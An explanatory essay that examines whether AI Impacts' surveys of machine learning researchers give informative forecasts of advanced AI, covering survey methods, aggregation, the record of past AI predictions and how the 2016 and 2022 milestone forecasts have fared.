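# Do AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers tell us when advanced AI will arrive?

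## What do the surveys ask, and what would make the answers informative?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers who publish on machine learning when AI will reach various levels of ability and how good or bad the effects might be. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, has led every round.

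Other people mostly quote the results as forecasts. The trade outlet PYMNTS covered the 2023 round under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats the date. Grace is more guarded, writing in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and advising readers to treat them as rough estimates.

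The same document defends the survey's methods at length. This is not a contradiction, because a survey can accurately measure what researchers believe even if the researchers are wrong. Most of Grace's defence concerns whether the answers represent opinion in the field, rather than whether that opinion is correct.

### Who answers

AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, about 92%, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Offered a $50 reward, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round drew only on NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents, 17% of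 those contacted. The 2016 round had 352 respondents.

Grace's FAQ listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates have moved earlier again.

Five out of six people did not reply, so those who did may be unrepresentative. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AI risk little reason to treat it differently from anyone else. AI Impacts also looked up details of the people who did not reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate, and women at 66%. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expect advanced AI earlier than others do, so their underrepresentation should make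 the headline dates slightly too late.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They report that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and they take this as a sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the dates come from people who had not thought extensively about the subject.

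### What they forecast

The 2047 date in the headlines is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to disregard work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It also asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the date is conditional on that assumption. HLMI is more demanding than the phrase "human-level intelligence" suggests, because machines must outperform human workers at every task and cost less, rather than be roughly as able as a person.

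A smaller group of respondents (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI) instead gives dates for the full automation of labor, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents first work through four examples (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. In every round, the dates for full automation have been more than sixty years later than those for HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and one would expect the two events to happen close together. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the gap exists.

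The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, called milestones, including folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay and building a payment-processing website from scratch. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gets four milestones, which yields around 250 estimates per task. The milestones attract less attention than HLMI, but they are far more useful for checking the forecasters, because the combined answers in 2023 gave all but six of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

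### How they answer, and how the answers become one date

AI Impacts asks every timing question in one of two forms, and each respondent sees only one form throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent states how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and might answer 8, 25 and 70 years. In the fixed-years form, a respondent states the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, and might answer 10%, 35% and 60%. Both forms give three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

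The fixed-years question has produced later dates than the other form in every round. This is a framing effect, because both forms describe the same curve and should give the same dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know which form is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

The team turns thousands of triplets into one date by first fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family often used for waiting times, and gives that person's probability that the event will have happened by any given year. The team then averages the curves year by year. The headline date of the aggregate forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

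This differs from the median answer. Suppose three respondents' curves stand at 90%, 45% and 15% by year 20. The average is 50%, so the aggregate date is year 20. But the middle respondent does not reach 50% until later, perhaps year 23, and that would be the median of the three individual dates. The gap can be large in real data. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor is 100 years, while the aggregate for the same round is 120 years. The 2047 figure is also an aggregate, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents it as a median estimate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. A different family of curves, or a different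 way of averaging, could produce a different year from the same answers.

The headline dates for the three earlier rounds are these:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and both versions are in circulation. According to the preprint, the date changed because of small corrections to the code and data cleaning. The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but then became thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 aggregate also gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so the spread around the 2047 midpoint is very wide.

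### What "informative" means

A forecast is informative if learning it should move a reasonable reader's estimate towards the truth. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy. For example, a reader who expects HLMI in 2100 might hear of the survey and move halfway to its date of 2047, to about 2073. If HLMI then arrives in 2060, the survey was wrong by thirteen years but still cut the reader's error from forty years to about thirteen. A reader who already expected 2058 would have done better to ignore the survey. How useful a forecast is therefore depends partly on what its reader already knew.

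Nobody knows the true date, so readers can't run this check in advance, but they can ask whether forecasts produced this way tend to move estimates in the right direction. For that to happen, researchers' answers have to depend somehow on how close advanced AI is. If researchers replied "about thirty years" whatever the state of the technology, we would learn nothing from the reply, even if they happened to give it exactly thirty years before advanced AI arrived.

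A group's combined forecast can be accurate even when its members disagree widely. If one person says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one of them is badly wrong. AI Impacts concedes that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, but notes that this implies nothing about the group's combined judgement. Suppose the event happens in 2060, and six researchers guess 2030, 2035, 2040, 2082, 2090 and 2100. Every guess is wrong by at least twenty years, but the early and late errors cancel out, so the median, halfway between 2040 and 2082, is 2061.

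Now suppose that all six also mistakenly assume that computing power will grow much more slowly than it does, which makes each guess thirty years later. The guesses become 2060, 2065, 2070, 2112, 2120 and 2130. The median becomes 2091, which is 31 years late, although one researcher is now exactly right. The earliest and latest guesses are seventy years apart in both cases, so someone looking only at the answers could not tell which group's median was more accurate.

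Nor do more respondents help. Write each guess as the true date plus a shared bias *b* plus a personal error, where the personal errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *s* years. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is then

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

Only the second term shrinks as the sample grows. If *s* is 30 years, then with the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the personal errors would typically throw the average off by about nine months, while a shared bias of 30 years would not shrink at all. The narrow confidence band around the 2023 curve therefore doesn't measure accuracy. Grace and colleagues explain that it is narrower than the 2022 band because a larger sample estimates average opinion more precisely, and that respondents' views had not converged.

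The case for the surveys depends on whether researchers' errors are mostly personal or mostly shared. There is reason to suspect that many are shared, since respondents read the same papers and changing the form of a question shifts their answers in a consistent direction. Grace and colleagues leave open how informative the aggregates are. Comparing forecasts with events is a better test than arguing in the abstract.

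### Scoring a forecast

A single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If someone gives a milestone a 70% chance and it doesn't arrive, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because it should happen three times in ten. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty milestones, about fourteen should occur. If only eight do, the forecaster expects milestones too soon.

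A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If five of ten milestones will be reached on time, someone who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which five. The Brier score addresses this by penalising vagueness as well as error. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

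Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a milestone that is reached and 30% to one that is not. If we count reached as 1 and not reached as 0, the errors are 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, which square to 0.04 and 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these squares, 0.065. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, which is much worse. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, since giving 90% to something that doesn't happen produces a squared error of 0.81.

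The ESPAI forecasts include an aggregate curve that gives a probability for every year, so once a year has passed, we can compare the probability for each milestone with what happened. However, a general speed-up in AI would make many milestones arrive early, so a few dozen results provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

Almost none of the forecasts for HLMI itself can be scored. The 2023 forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, for example, will earn a Brier score of 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. Neither score would reveal much about calibration, since even well-calibrated 10% forecasts come true one time in ten.

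## Does the record of earlier AI predictions show that experts cannot forecast AI?

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. The famous predictions did badly. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and other quotations to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He was examining a view he had often heard, that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

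People remember such quotations partly because the predictions failed, so the quotations are a poor sample of what experts expected. A fairer test requires a systematic collection of predictions.

### The 2012 study

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. If a predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

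Armstrong and Kaj Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at them. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well at repetitive tasks that break into parts and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI is making a one-off judgement about a machine nobody has built, and may wait decades to learn the answer. Only one of the ten task features that Armstrong and Sotala list clearly favours AI forecasters, namely that people expect them to make some errors.

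Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes reliably from money and effort, such as the steady improvement of computer chips, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is much harder to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove a major conjecture. Many forecasters estimate when computers will match the brain's computing power and predict human-level AI for that date. This method works only if AI requires no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left that step out of their argument.

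The data seemed to support these doubts. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was "no indication that experts brought any added value". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the comparison and reported a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'.

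There would be little point in surveying thousands of machine learning researchers for ESPAI if journalists and amateurs would give the same answers.

### The misread column

In May 2016, Katja Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

Grace's first clue was that their public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This entry seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument would therefore have gone into the other group, along with most of the amateurs.

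The numbers fit this explanation. The label "expert authority" appeared on 62 predictions, which is also the number of supposed experts in the paper, and the other 33 predictions match the number of supposed non-experts. No other column could plausibly have recorded expertise, and Sotala himself suggested that this had happened.

Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because each had made several predictions and not all of them were given the same label. These repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other placements were odd too. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

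Armstrong and Sotala had actually compared, roughly speaking, predictions that appealed to expert opinion with predictions that did not. Grace did not find the similarity between the two groups surprising, because the same person may give reasons on one occasion and not on another. Kurzweil's predicted date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions trends in hardware.

Grace did not have time to classify all 95 predictions properly. Armstrong instead supplied new figures using four groups, one of which was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the part of the field that aims directly at human-level AI:

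| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, as AGI researchers resemble futurists, while people outside all three specialist groups are much more likely to expect a long wait. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages are based on few people. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the collection with 65 predictions, lists only 13 from AGI researchers, so the 54% figure represents seven people. The 13% for "others" probably represents one person out of eight.

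The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts predict like amateurs, but it doesn't show that experts predict better, because either group could be closer to the truth when their predictions differ.

### Do new predictions resemble the failed ones?

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Predictions of a short wait fail sooner than predictions of a long one, so any collection of failed predictions overrepresents short waits.

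Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failed predictions are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. The failed predictions are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits did not change. If the failed predictions and the full set look the same, as they did in 2012, then later forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones. The resemblance is a sign that old and new predictions differ, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

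AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000. Both groups put AI about equally far in the future, and chance could easily explain any difference. The exceptions are the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of six random predictions all falling below the median is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

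Later predictions put AI about as many years away as earlier ones did, which is not reassuring. People who keep saying "in about twenty years" as the decades pass may not be responding to evidence at all. But they could also be consistent, and might even be right. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, whatever has gone before, will always give it even odds of happening within the next twenty years.

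Other parts of the 2012 paper did not depend on the misread column. Experts did disagree by decades, and the conditions for learning to forecast AI are poor. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", although such dates make up little more than a quarter of predictions by AI researchers outside AGI.

### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

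Another common reason for dismissing AI predictions is that the people making them want to live to see advanced AI. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives.

The idea began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected the public predictions she could find of when this would be possible, and compared each one with the year its predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case.

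Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, recounted the story in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium, and named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly also gathered predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. About half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because a thirty-year-old who expects the singularity in forty years fits it without any wishful thinking.

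AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a better check: whether older people expect AI sooner, as they would if the law were strong. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive when they reached that age, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years, a 50-year-old in thirty and a 70-year-old in ten. Each additional year of age would shorten the predicted wait by one year, giving a correlation of −1 between the two.

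Real predictions would be messier. Suppose that the predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and that influences unrelated to age scatter their predictions around the law with a standard deviation of 30 years. The correlation would then be

−15 / √(15² + 30²) ≈ −0.45.

The correlation between age and predicted waiting time in the MIRI data was −0.017. Squaring this shows that age accounts for roughly 0.03% of the variation in predicted waiting times.

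A few people in the dataset gave extremely distant dates, and such outliers can obscure a correlation. Armstrong and Sotala's own test is less vulnerable to them. They took 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy and counted how many put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. Twelve did, or 22%. An eleven-year window would contain about that share if the gaps between predicted AI and expected death were spread evenly over fifty years, so there was no sign that predictions clustered around the predictor's expected death.

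These results count against one form of wishful thinking, in which people fit the date to their own remaining years. Neither test would detect wishful thinking that affects all ages equally. If enthusiasts of every age moved their predictions twenty years earlier because they were eager for AI, their dates would be too early but would not depend on age. AI Impacts suggests checking for this by asking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. It also points out that the law may hold for mind uploading, which might save the predictor's life, but not for human-level AI. Forecasters with no personal stake in the date may still not know when AI will arrive.

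### Disagreement and bias

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) weighs together the main reasons to distrust AI predictions. AI Impacts began running ESPAI the following year, so it has a stake in whether such forecasts are considered worthwhile, but its review concedes a good deal to skeptics.

It accepts that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, since they differ by up to a century, but it does not accept that this makes the combined forecast useless. Some of the disagreement may only be about words. When an interviewer asked about machines "roughly as good as humans", the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, chose instead to answer about machines doing around 80% of human jobs. Their dates could differ even if they agreed about how the technology would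 develop.

Experts predict some things well. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson decades before anyone detected it, and chemists routinely predict the outcomes of reactions. AI Impacts thinks AI probably belongs with the less predictable subjects, but says it has not investigated how poor predictions in those subjects are.

Shared errors are the greater worry, and AI Impacts identifies two biases that would push most predictions towards dates that are too early.

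The first bias is that optimists are more likely to become experts. Someone who thinks AI is about to succeed has more reason to join the field than someone who thinks it is hopeless, and the same applies to AI researchers deciding whether to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds this pattern in predictions made since 2000. The median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field, though the last group had only six people. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, so it could account for up to about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

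The gaps might also exist because AGI researchers understood something that others had missed, which led them to expect AI sooner. AI Impacts says this is hard to rule out. ESPAI respondents have since moved their forecasts earlier, which is some reason to take the possibility seriously, although a whole field can move in the wrong direction.

The second bias affects which predictions people hear about. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. A reader who collects the predictions will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten is about 2050.

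The MIRI collection contained a real case of this. Kurzweil had bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's. People who think AI is close also have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print what they write.

Surveys can help estimate the size of this second bias, because people who would never publish a prediction will still answer a survey question. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, the survey dates were generally later. In one set of interviews, the median date from AI researchers was 11 years later than in comparable statements, while the median from AGI researchers was 2 years earlier. The median in a 2005 survey was 23 years later than in comparable statements. From these rough comparisons, AI Impacts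 estimates that publication bias makes the median public prediction less than a decade too early.

ESPAI should largely avoid this problem, because AI Impacts invites everyone who has published in certain places and records whatever they answer. It is still exposed to the first bias, because everyone invited has chosen to work on machine learning. But it draws on the whole field, whereas several earlier surveys concentrated on AGI researchers.

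AI Impacts guesses that, overall, people should trust AI predictions less than predictions on many other subjects, but that they may still be "fairly informative". The first claim has better support than the second. The review shows that the usual objections do not prove the predictions worthless, but it gives no examples of AI forecasters getting a date right.

### What researchers said when someone asked them

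The oldest known survey on the subject gives a very different impression of early AI research from the famous quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Among other things, it asked how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists the 63 answers:

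| Years until adult-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Nearly three-quarters of the respondents to Michie's survey expected human-level AI to take fifty years or more, at a time when many in the field were supposedly predicting it within a decade or two. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median of fifty years was longer than the median in almost every later survey, where thirty to forty years was typical.

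The MIRI collection gave these researchers hardly any weight. It recorded some surveys as single predictions, and Grace found that this poll had apparently been entered twice by accident. Apart from the poll, the collection had only eleven predictions from before 1980. Anyone judging early experts from the database was therefore relying mostly on a few people who had chosen to speak in public, and could easily overlook the polled researchers, who were more than five times as numerous.

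Some of the public statements are also unreliable as records of what people believed. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying this, and that researchers who met Darrach accused him of inventing quotations. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. But he went on to describe the jobs in which people would keep their greatest advantage, so it is not clear that he had human-level AI in mind. Muehlhauser concludes that there was real hype between 1956 and 1973, but that popular accounts exaggerate it.

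The poll has its own weaknesses. Respondents had no option between twenty and fifty years, so someone who thought thirty-five might have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about how the poll worked and that it is unclear whether he ran it. Sotala took the results as a hint that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions. AI Impacts objects that he compared a poll from the early 1970s with statements mostly from recent decades, so the difference might come from the period instead. But the few public statements that survive from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, so a comparison within the same period would have shown an even wider gap.

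After Michie's survey, Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. The bad reputation of AI forecasting therefore comes almost entirely from public statements, and is weak evidence of how an invited sample of researchers would have done. Michie's respondents did better than that reputation suggests, but not necessarily because they knew more. Seventeen of the 63 gave dates that had passed by 1992 without human-level AI. The other 46 may have avoided that mistake because they understood how hard the problem was, or just because they were cautious. Michie himself wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting progress in machine intelligence, and that for the time being he could only record samples of opinion.

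## How have the surveys' own forecasts turned out?

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave dates for 32 milestones as well as for HLMI. Most of the milestone dates have now passed, so we can compare many separate forecasts with events, which was not possible with Michie's poll.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) scored the milestones in March 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He used only the answers to the fixed-probabilities question, because the shortest period in the fixed-years question was ten years and only six and a half had passed since the survey. A milestone counts as "feasible" if a leading lab could achieve it within a year, so he looked at what the panel had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey and allowed labs one more year to produce a public result.

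He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The panel had expected about nine, and its Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Levermore also rescored the forecasts after changing the length of every predicted wait. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. The panel therefore seems to have judged the overall pace of progress fairly well, although his method exaggerates the effect of a delay. He rounded each probability down to the last one the panel had given, and many answers fall on exactly five years, so even a small delay pushes them outside the window.

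Finally, he reassigned the forecasts at random among the milestones. The score rose to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the panel knew which areas of AI would advance fastest.

A comparison that Levermore did not make casts doubt on this last point. Suppose a forecaster knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each of them a 31% chance. Using Levermore's grades, the Brier score would be

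(10 × 0.69² + 22 × 0.31²) / 32 ≈ 0.215.

The panel did hardly any better than the imaginary forecaster, even though it gave different tasks very different dates. The imaginary forecaster's hindsight makes little difference, because giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which adds up to the panel's own total of nine, would have scored 0.216. Nearly all of the panel's success therefore came from getting the total right.

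The shuffled forecasts did worse because shuffling assigned the panel's confident predictions to the wrong tasks. Someone who doesn't know which tasks are easy has no reason to give any of them 90%. Levermore also tried only one random shuffle, which scored worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles.

The panel had some ability to tell which milestones were more likely. After rounding, it gave eight milestones at least a 50% chance, and four of them (50%) happened. It gave the other 24 a chance of about 10% or less, and six of them (25%) happened. The panel was far too confident that these 24 would not happen, and the six that did account for about 70% of the total penalty. They included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions, which fits Levermore's impression that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and more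 slowly in games and robotics.

A few disputed grades could change the result. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, the forum version of the post, Levermore changed his grades for two milestones, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in computer games. This moved the panel's score from 0.19 to 0.21, a bigger change than the gap between the panel's score and the imaginary forecaster's.

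### The 2022 panel

In June 2023 the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was at first even more impressed. By his count, the 2016 panel's median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six. The panel had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The only result outside the panel's 10% to 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, where AI had still not beaten the best human players.

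His opinion changed when he looked at the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group answered the same questions. He counted nine milestones as reached, and the 2022 panel's median date was too late for all nine. For eight of them, the panel had thought there was less than a 10% chance of success that early.

AI had already reached some of these milestones before the survey. A poker program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 panel's median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had no reason to find these questions strange, but their median answers still ranged from four to ten years.

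The count of nine milestones met early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The 2022 panel's earliest median date was 2024, so in June 2023 any milestone already met had to be early, and none could yet be late. The number met so quickly is more informative. Three of the nine had been met before the survey, leaving 29 still open. If each of those had a 10% chance of being met within a year, about three would have been, but six were. The panel's dates were probably too late, but six milestones, five of them met by a single product, are not much evidence of how late.

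Alexander also found that the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. The panel expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first.

### Platt's law

One panel did well and the next, drawn from the same field and answering the same questions, did badly. Alexander suggests that this happened because respondents were not really estimating dates. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is that people always predict transformative AI about thirty years ahead. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting, but far enough away that nobody will ask the forecaster for details.

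Alexander extends the idea to shorter waits. If people simply say "six years" about any problem that seems hard but not hopeless, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, although both gave the same answer.

Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates would have stayed the same if respondents had a fixed calendar year in mind, and moved six years later if they thought of the dates as a fixed number of years away. The median movement was three years, which Alexander describes as about halfway between the two.

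But a forecast date can also move later for good reasons. The 2016 panel's median date for folding laundry had already passed by the summer of 2022, so respondents had to choose a later one. The poker date moved eight years later, which is harder to justify because AI had already succeeded at poker. The dates for three milestones moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems (by 29 years), winning the Putnam mathematics competition (by 24 years) and writing a bestselling novel (by 14 years).

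Later answers fit the law less well. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the expected dates for 15 had moved later, as the law would predict. However, the expected dates for the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average. They would have moved more than a year later if respondents had kept the expected waits the same. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The HLMI dates have never followed the law. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Respondents may choose a comfortable number of years when they have little evidence, but they do change their answers after a conspicuous advance.

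### The milestones in 2026

By the middle of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates from 2016 had passed, and the ten-year forecasts from the fixed-years question had reached their target date. Nobody appears to have published a full rescoring, but several milestones are clear enough to grade individually. The forecasts below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median dates and the chances by 2026 come from two different groups of respondents.

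| Milestone | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Reached in 2019 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Reached in 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Reached in 2023 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2026 | 50% | Reached in 2021 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Reached in December 2025 |
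| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 5% | Reached in 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 55% | Not reached by June 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Not reached by June 2023 |

The outcomes for poker, factual questions, essays, Python, laundry and Angry Birds come from Alexander. Laundry and Angry Birds missed their median dates, even if AI has achieved them since. The panel had given Angry Birds a 90% chance of being achieved by 2022, and it missed that date too.

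The largest errors were in mathematics. The Putnam is a six-hour exam for undergraduates in North America. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver system solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 exam, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the top score among the 4,335 human entrants was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2.

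AxiomProver finished only eight problems within the exam time, worth at most 80 points, so it would not have matched the best student under exam conditions. But the survey's wording sets no time limit, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records that the system solved the other four problems in the following days. A second system soon solved all 12 as well. Its developers told the Lean community that they had built it from general-purpose models rather than ones trained specially for mathematics.

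The theorem milestone is harder to date. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, the author thought the prediction had failed, though less clearly than it first seemed. The survey's milestone requires more than a single paper. AI must prove theorems publishable in such journals routinely and without help, and must also come up with them. Even on a strict reading, the forecast of 2066 now looks decades too late.

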